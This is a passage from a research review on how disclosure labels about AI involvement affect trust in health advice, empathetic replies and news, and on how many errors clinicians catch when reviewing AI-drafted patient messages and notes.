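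Willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust did. In the first experiment, it did not differ reliably between the groups. In the second, participants were less willing to follow the doctor who looked at the images and the AI's diagnosis together than the doctors with descriptive AI, but not detectably less willing than they were to follow the doctor without AI. Every vignette ended in a worrying result that called for treatment, and a person may well accept treatment "to be on the safe side" from a doctor they don't entirely trust. The participants were also about 25 years old on average and mostly women, many of them part-time students, so they don't represent typical glaucoma patients well.

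### Advice that sounds wrong, and writing that sounds right

People respond to other features of advice besides its label. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, compared the effects of label and content in a July 2025 study. They told 1,502 US adults that health advice came from a licensed nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse" described as custom-trained on medical data. Some participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

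The human nurse's advice scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. The difference between the two AI sources was within chance, so the professional title and medical training data did not measurably raise the AI nurse's credibility. Expected advice scored 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AI sources. Whether the advice was surprising had more effect than its source on whether participants said the patient should take it.

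Landrum and colleagues found that people considered the nurse's advice somewhat more believable, and that this advantage was about the same for expected and surprising advice, with no detectable interaction. The lack of an interaction is the most useful result for calibration. An expert's word should help most when people's intuitions are mistaken, but people did not use the nurse's expertise specifically to get past those intuitions.

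Surprising advice lost more credibility in the chest pain scenario (0.48 points) than in a scenario about diet and cholesterol (0.20). All the advice was accurate, so this looks like underreliance, but it is not obviously unreasonable. Staying at home with a heart attack is far worse than going to hospital with heartburn, so a reader who can't check the advice has reason to be more skeptical of advice to stay at home.

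The preference for a human was also not universal. Participants who were more sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18) and the human nurse as slightly less competent. A "reviewed by a clinician" label might therefore increase trust least among the people who most distrust clinicians, though Landrum and colleagues did not test a source that combined AI and human input.

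The writing itself also affects trust. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* varied a text's true source and its stated source separately, in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. In the survey, a "human" label raised trust by 0.22 points on a five-point scale compared with an "AI" label, while text actually written by AI scored 0.08 points higher than text by professionals. In the laboratory, the label had the smaller effect, 0.13 points compared with 0.23 for AI authorship. Participants praised AI answers for being simpler and better structured.

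A health website could therefore gain about as much trust by having an AI rewrite its pages as by putting a professional's name on them, though neither change would make the content more accurate. Trusting the AI's answers was safe in this experiment because the researchers had compared them with the professionals' answers and removed any with harmful content. An ordinary chatbot's answers don't go through this check, and wrong ones can be just as well structured.

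### Replies meant to comfort

In the medical studies, people found the same reply less empathetic and less reliable when they believed an AI had written it. Empathy may be less important in a message about a colonoscopy than in a reply to someone describing a bereavement, who is mostly looking for empathy.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in total. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but half the participants believed that another participant had written theirs.

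Both groups found the replies empathetic, but the "human" group found them more so. According to the publisher's press release in Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, people who believed a human had replied also felt more comfort, validation and happiness, and less distress and annoyance. In the opening study, the "human" label raised empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations, about the same as the effect in medicine. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study as a class project with a newer AI model and found an effect of 0.47. With 272 participants left after exclusions, this result is compatible with the original figure and suggests that better models have not eliminated the difference.

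The label's effect depended on the kind of empathy a reply expressed. In one study, researchers had the AI emphasise understanding the person's emotions, sharing them, or caring about the person's welfare. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the label made almost no difference to replies that showed understanding but mattered for those that expressed shared feeling or concern. People seem willing to accept that a machine has understood what happened to them, but "I'm so sorry, I feel for you" is a claim about the writer's own feelings, which is false if the writer has none.

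Rubin and colleagues also offered a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many participants chose to wait, and would have waited days, according to *Study*, a Jerusalem Post news report on the research. They expected a person to understand them better, care more and leave them less lonely. People who chose the AI mostly wanted speed or were curious. The Harvard Business School AI Institute adds that some participants chose to wait just so that a human would read their account, even if no reply came.

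### Suspected help, and what people choose

Some participants in the "human" group suspected that their correspondent had used AI. Scimex reports that these suspicions were associated with lower ratings for empathy, positive emotion and support. This resembles the result for the doctor who used AI, since in both cases people gave the human less credit when they thought AI was partly involved. But the researchers did not assign people to be suspicious, so a reply that felt generic could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating.

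Zhao looked for the same pattern and found no reliable evidence that suspicion mattered more for "human" replies than for "AI" ones. The regression coefficients imply that ratings of "human" replies fell by around 0.3 points for each standard deviation increase in suspicion, but the estimate is imprecise. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, where mental health clinicians guessed the authorship of psychological advice at about chance level and gave better ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written. They may have favoured answers they attributed to an expert, or they may have assumed that the better answers were an expert's.

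If suspicion does lower the value of a message, it could also harm people who write without AI. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may lose their perceived sincerity as people begin to assume that AI wrote all of them. Someone who spends an hour on a condolence letter would then get less credit for it because the recipient can't tell that a person wrote it.

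Experiments with identical text leave out differences in how humans and AI write. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between truthfully labeled human and AI replies. In the first three of their four studies, people chose the human in 57%, 58% and 62% of trials. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies. The difference was about 0.2 points in the third, where the human replies came from crisis responders and from ordinary people whose replies had earned high ratings for empathy.

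Outside judges react similarly. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that people who read such exchanges preferred the AI's replies even when they knew who had written them. Labeling a reply as AI-written can lower its rating, as the review *AI-Generated Empathy* also concludes, but the content of the AI's replies raises ratings by more than the label lowers them.

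Participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies therefore often chose the source whose replies comforted them less. This was a mistake if they wanted only comfort, much like rejecting an algorithm that outperforms a human adviser, but not if they wanted a person to respond to them, which only the human option provided.

### Evidence of accuracy, or part of what people want

We can separate these cases by asking whether people would still want a human if they knew the words would be the same. A visitor who asks the pharmacy's website about a painkiller would not, because the specialist matters to them only as a sign that the answer is right. At the other extreme, participants waited for someone to read their story even though no reply would follow. A human could not have made any output more accurate, so the participants must have valued the reading itself.

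The distinction changes what makes a human label honest. For the painkiller question, the label's value depends on how often clinicians catch errors in AI drafts, which requires separate evidence. For a message of sympathy, it depends far more on whether someone read the sender's story and meant the reply. A counsellor who approves 200 AI-written messages an hour might remove every harmful sentence and still give none of the senders the attention they believe they received. In Rubin's studies, no participant in the "human" group received a reply written by a human, even if the reply made them feel good.

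Calibration needs adapting for the same reason. "I'm sorry about your father" isn't right or wrong in the way that a claim about a drug interaction is, so the share of such messages that people accept is a poor measure of calibration. The relevant comparison is between how often people believe that a person attended to them and how often one did. But supportive conversations also contain advice, and a warm reply that encourages someone to stop taking their medication is wrong in the ordinary sense. A user who takes warmth as a sign of good advice could rely too much on that advice.

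In medicine, the two motives are mixed, sometimes within one complaint. Patients often object that an AI will overlook what is particular about them, a worry psychologists call uniqueness neglect. In Schaffernak and colleagues' second experiment, this worry was greater when the doctor looked at the AI's diagnosis alongside the images (3.46 out of 7) than when the doctor used no AI (2.93). The worry could be about accuracy, since a diagnosis that ignores a patient's history may be wrong, but it could equally reflect a wish for the doctor's attention. A published accuracy rate for patients like them would address only the concern about accuracy.

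Some philosophers doubt that the recipient's preference should settle the matter. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to an earlier argument by Perry, points out that a parent's empathy does not lose its value because a child fails to recognise it, and that therapy can help people who think badly of therapists. Attitudes towards AI could also change, so today's preference for humans may not be permanent. The argument about empathy also counts against false labels, because if the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient believes, making someone believe that a human cared is not enough to provide that value.

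People don't always want a human's attention. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 participants on support after minor unpleasant experiences. People were less afraid of being judged after receiving support from an AI than from a human, and this reduced fear was associated with better well-being. Someone who hears an embarrassing confession can care about it and still think less of the person who made it. A user who chose a chatbot to avoid that judgment would have a reason to stop confiding in it if they learned that a staff member reads every conversation.

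## News articles that disclose AI use and human editing

Readers who see only the words "AI-generated" on a news article have to guess how much the journalists did. AI may have only tidied a reporter's sentences, or it may have chosen the topic and written the whole article. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments on what readers guess and how their guesses affect whether they believe a headline.

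In the first experiment, nearly 2,000 Americans rated 16 headlines in late summer 2023. Half the headlines were true and half were false. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote half of them, and people wrote the rest. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on some or all of the AI headlines, and one group also saw it on some of the human ones. The label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points on average. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, and for human and AI ones. Labeling a headline as false lowered the ratings by 9.33 points, which suggests that participants did not treat "AI-generated" as another word for "false".

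In March 2024, Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment with about 3,000 participants in the US and UK, this time varying what they told people the label meant. The table shows the effects on a six-point scale that combines ratings of accuracy and willingness to share.

| What participants read about "AI-generated" | Compared with no label | Compared with an unexplained label |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.10 | |
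| A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | None detected | +0.14 |
| A journalist chose the topic, and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | None detected | +0.11 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 | +0.02 (within chance) |

People responded to the unexplained label much as they did to a description of full automation. The penalty disappeared when they learned that a journalist had written the article or that AI had written only a first draft.

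Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume AI wrote the text "with no human supervision", which goes a little further than their evidence. Their definitions varied who chose the topic and who wrote the text, but none covered whether anyone checked the finished article, although such a review is a ground for dropping the label under EU law. When asked directly what "AI-generated" means, participants agreed most with "AI wrote the whole article" (5.11 out of 7) and tended to disagree that AI had selected the topic (3.29). They seem to assume that AI writes the text, but not necessarily that no people are involved in producing the article.

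### Readers want disclosure but trust the story less

Readers ask news organisations to disclose their use of AI, but may trust them less for doing so. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, found both in one experiment, and later named this problem the "dilemma of AI disclosure".

In an experiment in the second half of 2023, 1,483 Americans each read one of three articles that a start-up's AI had written, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. All the articles carried the byline of an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". Participants who saw an AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 among those who did not. The gap, a little under 0.2 standard deviations, is smaller than the penalties in the medical studies. Yet more than 80% of both groups said news organisations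 should alert their audience when they use AI.

The label described a fully autonomous system, which is what Altay and Gilardi's participants had assumed. Participants who saw it thought less of the organisation, but they did not rate its article as less accurate or fair.

Trust fell most among people who had trusted the news most and people who knew most about how journalists work. People with little trust in the news did not change their view of the outlet. Readers who know what an editor does may be more troubled by the thought that no editor was involved, though the experiment did not test this.

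The AI label did little to lower trust when the article ended with links to the reports the AI had used. Such links help readers calibrate their trust better than a reassuring sentence does, because readers can check the article against its sources. However, Toff and Simon did not measure whether anyone followed the links, and their label did not mention human checking.

In the research behind Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, real newsrooms tried disclosures that mentioned human editing. Trusting News, which trains journalists, had already run a survey in which 94% of respondents wanted journalists to disclose AI use and 91.5% considered it very important to know whether and how a human had reviewed the content. WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026), a public radio report, dates that survey to 2024 and the newer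 research to 2025.

In newer research, ten newsrooms in the US, Brazil and Switzerland added disclosures of AI use to published stories and invited readers to fill in a survey. A journalist had reviewed the AI-assisted content in every case, and most of the disclosures said so. Even so, 42% of respondents said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, while 30% said more likely.

These percentages probably overstate the hostility of ordinary readers. People who answer a survey about AI tend to have strong views on it, and 30% of this group thought news organisations should never use it. Four in five had at least a bachelor's degree. There was also no comparison group, so respondents had to judge for themselves how the label had affected them. Many people can report losing trust even if none of them has lost much. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62% of participants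 estimated that AI labels would make headlines seem less true to them, but average ratings changed by less than three percentage points.

Concealing AI use can also reduce trust if readers find out. In an experiment with 997 people, *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) found that articles with an AI byline at the top were about as credible as those with a human byline. Participants who learned only later that the outlet had concealed its use of AI found both the article and its source less credible. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that some of the distrust comes from the concealment rather than the AI use itself.

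### Labels that mention a human

Trusting News and Toff also ran two controlled tests, which show more clearly what a sentence about human review contributes. In the first, 3,995 people read a story from an invented outlet. Some saw no label and some read that the outlet had used no AI. The others saw one of four AI disclosures:

- AI was used.
- AI was used, and how.
- The same, plus a statement about human review.
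- The same again, plus the reason for using AI.

People's confidence in the outlet and comfort with the label both rose as the disclosure became more detailed. But confidence was highest among those who saw no label or read that no AI had been used. Trusting News concludes that learning that AI was involved affected people more than any explanation reassured them. The sentence about review always followed an account of how the outlet had used AI, so the test does not show the effect of saying "a journalist checked this" on its own.

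The outlet had used AI to transcribe interviews, to analyse documents or to write a first draft that a human then revised. Trust fell by a small but statistically significant amount for transcription and document analysis, while the fall for drafting was not statistically significant. If readers penalised AI in proportion to its role, drafting should have reduced trust the most. The mention of human revision may have softened the reaction, or the three effects may be about equal.

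The second test, with 2,008 people, used real stories from Swiss Info and USA Today and found no significant loss of trust for AI summaries or translations. The familiar outlets and the links to their AI policies in the disclosures could each have helped maintain trust. But some participants had to hover over an icon to read the disclosure, and only 44% of them noticed it. Disclosure is unlikely to reduce trust among people who don't notice it, so the result is less encouraging than it looks.

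*Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider, compares three words for describing AI's role. In October 2025, 415 Americans read a short fashion story, laid out either as a Reuters article or as a company blog post. The researchers asked them how believable, accurate and authentic it was, and combined the answers into a score out of 7.

| Label | Credibility of the message (out of 7) |
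|---|---|
| AI-influenced | 5.03 |
| AI-assisted | 4.41 |
| AI-generated | 3.85 |

A footnote explaining the terms defined "AI-generated" as including human editing of the AI's text, but that label still scored lowest. The mention of editing may have helped somewhat, but the study had no unedited or unlabeled version that could show whether it did.

The gap between the top and bottom labels is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is very large for this research. It may be so large partly because Merle and colleagues dropped participants who could not recall the label, leaving a group that had paid attention to it. The question about authenticity may also have widened the gap, because a reader can believe every fact in an AI-written article and still hesitate to call it authentic.

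An earlier experiment found that crediting a person made much less difference. *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) had 1,641 people read news, travel descriptions, health posts or jokes. Each participant read three human-written texts, one labeled as written by a named person, one by a named person "with AI assistance" and one by AI.

| Rating (out of 5) | Human | Human with AI assistance | AI-generated |
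|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the content | 3.36 | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| How qualified the creator was | 3.34 | 3.26 | 3.23 |

The human label did slightly better than the other two, which did not differ from each other. Naming a human author on a label that also mentioned AI therefore did not improve a text's results, as with the doctors who worked with a chatbot. The labels had no significant effect on how trustworthy or original participants found the texts, and the pattern did not vary reliably between the four kinds of content. Almost no participants mentioned the label when explaining their preference.

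The creator's reputation suffered here but the text's did not, and Toff and Simon found the same pattern for their outlet. Merle and colleagues found the reverse, with labels changing the credibility of the message but not of the source. The difference may depend on how much readers already knew about the source. People already have an opinion of Reuters, whereas the label was one of the few things they could know about "Intelligent Press" or an unfamiliar author. This would also fit the milder results for Swiss Info and USA Today. However, Merle and colleagues' labels had no detectable effect on source credibility for either Reuters or the company blog, which counts against this explanation.

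### Specific tasks and longer explanations

If readers imagine full automation, naming the exact task that AI performed should help. *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) tested this in a conjoint experiment with 683 people. In this kind of experiment, researchers ask people to judge descriptions made up of several features, each set at random. For example, a participant might compare a political story from a national newspaper that used AI for translation with a sports story from a local paper that used no AI. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one matters on average, and can test many kinds of disclosure on a fairly small sample.

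Every task-specific disclosure lowered the perceived trustworthiness of the news, some more than others. The effects also depended on people's political position and their knowledge of how journalists use AI. Mattis and colleagues identified five groups with distinct preferences, so an average drop can hide readers who don't mind the disclosure at all. The experiment was done before April 2025, when a preprint, *Feeling iffy about generative AI*, reported the same overall result.

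The method may exaggerate the penalty, because a short list of features makes the AI disclosure prominent, while a person reading an article could easily skip it. Still, the result is consistent enough that precise wording alone seems unlikely to remove the penalty. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, an explanation restored belief in headlines that already carried an AI label, and participants may have been relieved to learn that "AI-generated" meant less than they had feared.

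Longer disclosures can also reveal more AI involvement than readers had suspected. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-line disclosure with a full paragraph. For lightly edited articles, the line vaguely mentioned "an extra layer" of AI editing. The paragraph listed AI help with structure, language and fact-checking, stated that a human journalist had reviewed, edited and approved everything, and gave an address for reporting errors. For mostly AI-written articles, the paragraph stated that human editors had reviewed the final version.

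Forty people took part, and the researchers excluded six who had overlooked a disclosure. Everyone read four articles without a disclosure and then eight with one. Of the 34 people analysed, 16 saw short disclosures and 18 saw detailed ones.

| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed, with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers asked to see | 31% | 42% | 46% |
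| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The assurance of human review clearly did not make the long disclosure more popular than the short one. But the long disclosure also included more detail about the AI and took longer to read, so the experiment does not show that the assurance itself was useless or harmful. The drop in trust appeared in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. Readers always saw the articles without a disclosure first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the change from the first column to the other two. The comparison between short and long disclosures avoids that problem but is based on only 34 people.

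Trusting News found that more detailed disclosures raised confidence, while Prajod and colleagues found that more detail lowered trust or made no difference. The Trusting News test deserves more weight because it had over a hundred times as many participants and assigned each of them to one version. Disclosing only that AI was used probably reduces trust more than also explaining how it was used and mentioning human review, but either probably leaves readers less trusting than no disclosure would.

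Participants' preferences do not reliably indicate which version they will trust. Twenty-two of the 34 participants preferred the detailed disclosure, and some participants complained that the one-line version did not assure them that a human had approved the article. Most of those who preferred the one-line version wanted the option to open a longer one.

### What readers do after seeing the label

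Most of these experiments measure trust, and there is less evidence on behaviour. In Prajod and colleagues' study, participants could spend a token to see an article's source, and they did so more often when they knew AI had been used. Careful readers of AI-assisted news should check the source, so this could be a benefit of disclosure even if trust falls. But the token revealed only the original outlet's logo and headline, so participants could verify little. In interviews, more participants attributed their choices to interest in the topic (22) than to trust (19).

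Participants mentioned trust most often when deciding whether to subscribe. After reading articles that the detailed disclosure described as mostly AI-written, only four of 18 said they would subscribe, compared with half of all participants before any disclosure. One said there was no point in subscribing to an outlet that made most of its stories with AI. However, the outlet was fictional and no one paid for a subscription.

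Readers might also stop reading. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* recorded whether people clicked "read more", and found that the effect of disclosure on clicking depended on whether the story was about politics, health or finance. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long describes an experiment on public health messages which suggests that people may also absorb less of what they do read. Its 1,500 participants retained 17% less information when they knew from the start that AI had produced the message. That loss matters if the message is accurate, and a questionnaire about trust would not measure it.

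Labels have a weak effect on sharing. In both of Altay and Gilardi's experiments, people were slightly less willing to share AI headlines with the label, but neither difference was statistically significant. *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* found no effect on sharing either. All these studies asked about intentions to share. Most people seldom share news, so a label cannot reduce their willingness much.

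A label that lowers trust may not make a message less persuasive, because a reader can distrust an author and still accept the argument. In July 2024, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* measured the views of 1,601 Americans before and after they read an AI-written case for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose 0.11 points more among participants who saw an AI label than among those who saw no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), and 1.04 points less than among those who saw a "human expert" label (−2.89 to 0.80). The labels did not detectably change how accurate participants judged the messages to be or how willing they were to share them, although nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

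The intervals rule out a large effect but are consistent with a loss of two or three points, about the size of the drop Altay and Gilardi found for headlines. The two studies are therefore more compatible than their titles suggest. The policy messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, and the researchers chose subjects on which few people held firm views. Someone with no prior opinion on importing medicines may find a clear argument useful regardless of who wrote it. The label also described the AI model as an "expert", which is more favorable than the wording a newspaper is likely to use.

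### Whether readers get better at spotting errors

None of these experiments shows that disclosing AI use helped readers tell accurate news from inaccurate news. Most could not have shown this because they did not include inaccurate articles. The policy messages, for instance, were corrected for any factual errors before the experiment began.

Altay and Gilardi did include false headlines. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points higher for accuracy than false ones on a six-point scale. The AI label lowered both ratings by similar amounts, so the gap stayed roughly the same. Labelling only the false headlines as false lowered their ratings by 0.58 points without detectably changing those of the true ones, which would widen the gap to about 1.9 points. An experiment by Longoni and colleagues (2022), which Toff and Simon summarise, also found that readers disbelieved AI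 headlines more often, whether the headlines were true or false.

In China, an AI label made people worse at separating fact from rumour. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had 433 people rate eight AI-written posts about food safety and disease prevention between March and May 2024. Four posts were correct, and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. A red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI" made the correct posts less credible and the misleading ones more credible. The warning may have made people less sure of their own judgements, drawing both sets of ratings towards the middle. Some may instead have taken a machine's involvement as a sign of objectivity.

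Readers may still be right to trust AI-written news less in general. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared 100 articles that detection software had flagged as AI-generated with 100 that it had classed as human-written. At least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, appeared in 41% of the articles flagged as AI-generated and 5% of those classed as human-written. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, however, the AI's headlines were no more likely to be false than the human ones, so any extra doubt about them was a mistake.

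A drop of two or three percentage points in belief looks too small given a difference of 41% to 5%. But uniform doubt is a crude response, since more than half of the flagged articles contained no invented claim that the researchers could find. The comparison also does not separate articles that an editor had checked from those published unchecked, so it does not show how much doubt an "AI-assisted, human-reviewed" article deserves.

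## AI-drafted patient messages and the errors reviewers miss

A human-reviewed text deserves more doubt the more errors its reviewer misses. Medicine has better figures on this than journalism, because researchers have planted errors in AI drafts and counted how many doctors noticed. A growing number of American health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician then edits and sends the replies. A patient who sees "reviewed by your doctor" under a reply will probably assume the doctor would have caught any serious mistake.

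As with the pharmacy's specialist, the line looks the same whether or not that assumption is right. A review that catches few mistakes is close to nominal, meaning that a person did the review but changed little in what patients receive.

### From draft to reply

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, a secure website where patients can ask about symptoms, test results or refills without booking a visit. The number of messages rose 157% during the pandemic and has stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. Clinicians often answer these messages outside working hours.

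AI drafting is meant to reduce this work. A language model drafts a reply in the clinician's inbox, and the clinician either edits and sends it or writes a new one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that most live trials took place in Epic's electronic health record software, often using GPT-4 with each hospital's own adjustments. Clinicians in these trials used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing.

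AI drafts save clinicians little time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research at NYU in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing could offset the gain. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, presented in 2026 and summarised by C4TBH, concluded that drafts may not consistently reduce the burden and could add editing work. This matters for safety because careful checking uses up the time saved. Opening the patient's medication list before replying can easily take more than 20 seconds, so a doctor keeps the whole gain only by trusting the draft.

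Frequent editing is also poor evidence that doctors catch errors. A doctor can shorten a draft, soften its tone and still leave the wrong dose in place. Researchers often record how much of the text clinicians change, which is a reasonable measure of their work but weak evidence of the share of errors they catch.

### How many errors doctors catch

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues had primary-care doctors answer patients' messages from AI drafts, and planted errors in some of the drafts to measure how many the doctors caught. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported that most of the doctors missed critical mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, put the catch rate in that study at about a quarter to a third for both factual errors and omissions.

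Doctors may read less carefully in a simulation because they don't know the patient and can't hurt anyone. But at work they have an inbox full of other messages, which could easily make them read even less carefully.

Reviewers do better on some other tasks. The table shows results that Fox and colleagues collected.

| Who checked what | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Primary-care doctors, AI-drafted replies to patients | About 25–33% |
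| Clinicians, omissions, with the source document beside them | 50.4% |
| Twelve radiologists, missing words that the surrounding text could reveal | 42–92%, average 61.8% |

Review can be much more effective than any of these. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make a sentence nonsensical, which probably helps reviewers notice them, but a reply that recommends the wrong follow-up can still read fluently.

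Omissions are hard for any reviewer to catch because there is nothing on the page to question. Fox and colleagues tested whether a second AI could find them in clinical notes. Across eight designs, the AI distinguished a flawed note from its correct version 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. It did better when it first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. Even so, the two best versions flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, about the share that Biro's doctors caught in a different task.

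The drafts that clinicians sign can contain many errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and write the medical note. Of 565 notes from simulated consultations, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. The usual reassurance is that a clinician signs every note. The audit covered the notes as the products wrote them, so it shows how often clinicians would need to correct a note, but not how reliably they do.

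Reviewers don't read every draft in full. Between January and March 2026, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed 56 staff at a Romanian hospital who regularly used generative AI for documentation (*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 2026). On average, they said they verified 70% of the outputs line by line, and 64% of the staff had come across at least one clinically relevant error. A reviewer who reads 70% of drafts closely and catches half the errors in those would catch only 35% of all errors, unless they also spot some in the drafts they skim.

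Staff who trusted the tools more reported checking less (ρ = −0.31). The survey cannot show which came first. Trust may have made people less careful, or people who checked less may have found fewer errors and so had less reason to distrust the tools.

### What patients are told

In late 2023, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System about replies to three invented patient messages, concerning a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either doctors or GPT-3.5 wrote each reply. Some replies came with a statement attributing them to a human or to AI, regardless of who had actually written them, and others came with no statement.

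| Statement about the author | Satisfied with the interaction |
|---|---|
| AI | 78% |
| Human | 82% |
| None | 81% |

On a five-point scale, the AI statement lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human statement and by 0.09 compared with no statement. The drop was small, as it was in the ratings of doctors who use AI. The AI's text raised satisfaction by 0.30 points, more than twice the drop from the AI statement. Replies with no statement scored about as well as those attributed to a human, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients may assume a human author unless told otherwise.

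The respondents were older and better educated than the committee as a whole, and they judged replies to someone else's problem. Physicians had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so the experiment could not show whether any of the statements made patients accept a mistake. In practice, a doctor reviews the AI's draft, but none of the three conditions described this.

The researchers then asked respondents to rank five possible disclosures, and 893 did. The most popular, which a third of them ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". Duke is adopting this wording, which is short and mentions automation but credits the doctor with the writing and leaves out what the doctor checked. A hospital could use it both for a reply the doctor had rewritten from the patient's record and for one the doctor had only glanced at before sending. Review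 also matters legally in California, which exempts reviewed messages from its AI disclaimer.

### When one checker relies on another

Two checks can catch fewer errors than expected if each checker relies on the other. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. The images started out blurred and students uncovered them with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board each student inspected and for how long.

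Some students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects, and were asked to double-check them. The marks were scripted to be perfect for the first three-quarters of the images, then to omit five of the last 24 defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students double-checking the marks found 3.3.

Both groups uncovered about the same area, spent about the same time and felt about equally responsible. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a hospital could not detect the problem by logging how long doctors keep each draft open.

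The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, which is weaker evidence. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and a typical student added 3.3, so together they would have found about 98%, compared with roughly 80% for students alone. Relying on a good first checker can therefore be sensible even if it makes the second checker worse.

Relying on a bad suggestion is more harmful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A senior doctor is therefore a better safeguard than a junior one, but the senior doctor's judgment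 is still far from independent of the AI's suggestion.

A second check would be very valuable if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. If each found 70% of errors, both would miss only 9%, and together they would find 91%. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports an experiment in which the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%, close to the figure of about 65% expected from two independent inspectors.

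In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that appeared to come from a reliable colleague. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, though the latter difference could have been due to chance. Doctors who review AI drafts are like these second inspectors, because they read the AI's answer before forming their own.

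A doctor may skim AI-drafted messages because the tool is usually right, while the hospital may accept a less accurate tool because a doctor reads every draft. Each decision looks reasonable as long as the other safeguard works.

### Do users check less after a human has reviewed?

No study appears to have directly measured whether people check AI outputs less because a human has reviewed them. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes a similar gap in the earlier research it discusses, which never directly tested whether trust in general reduces checking in everyday chatbot use.

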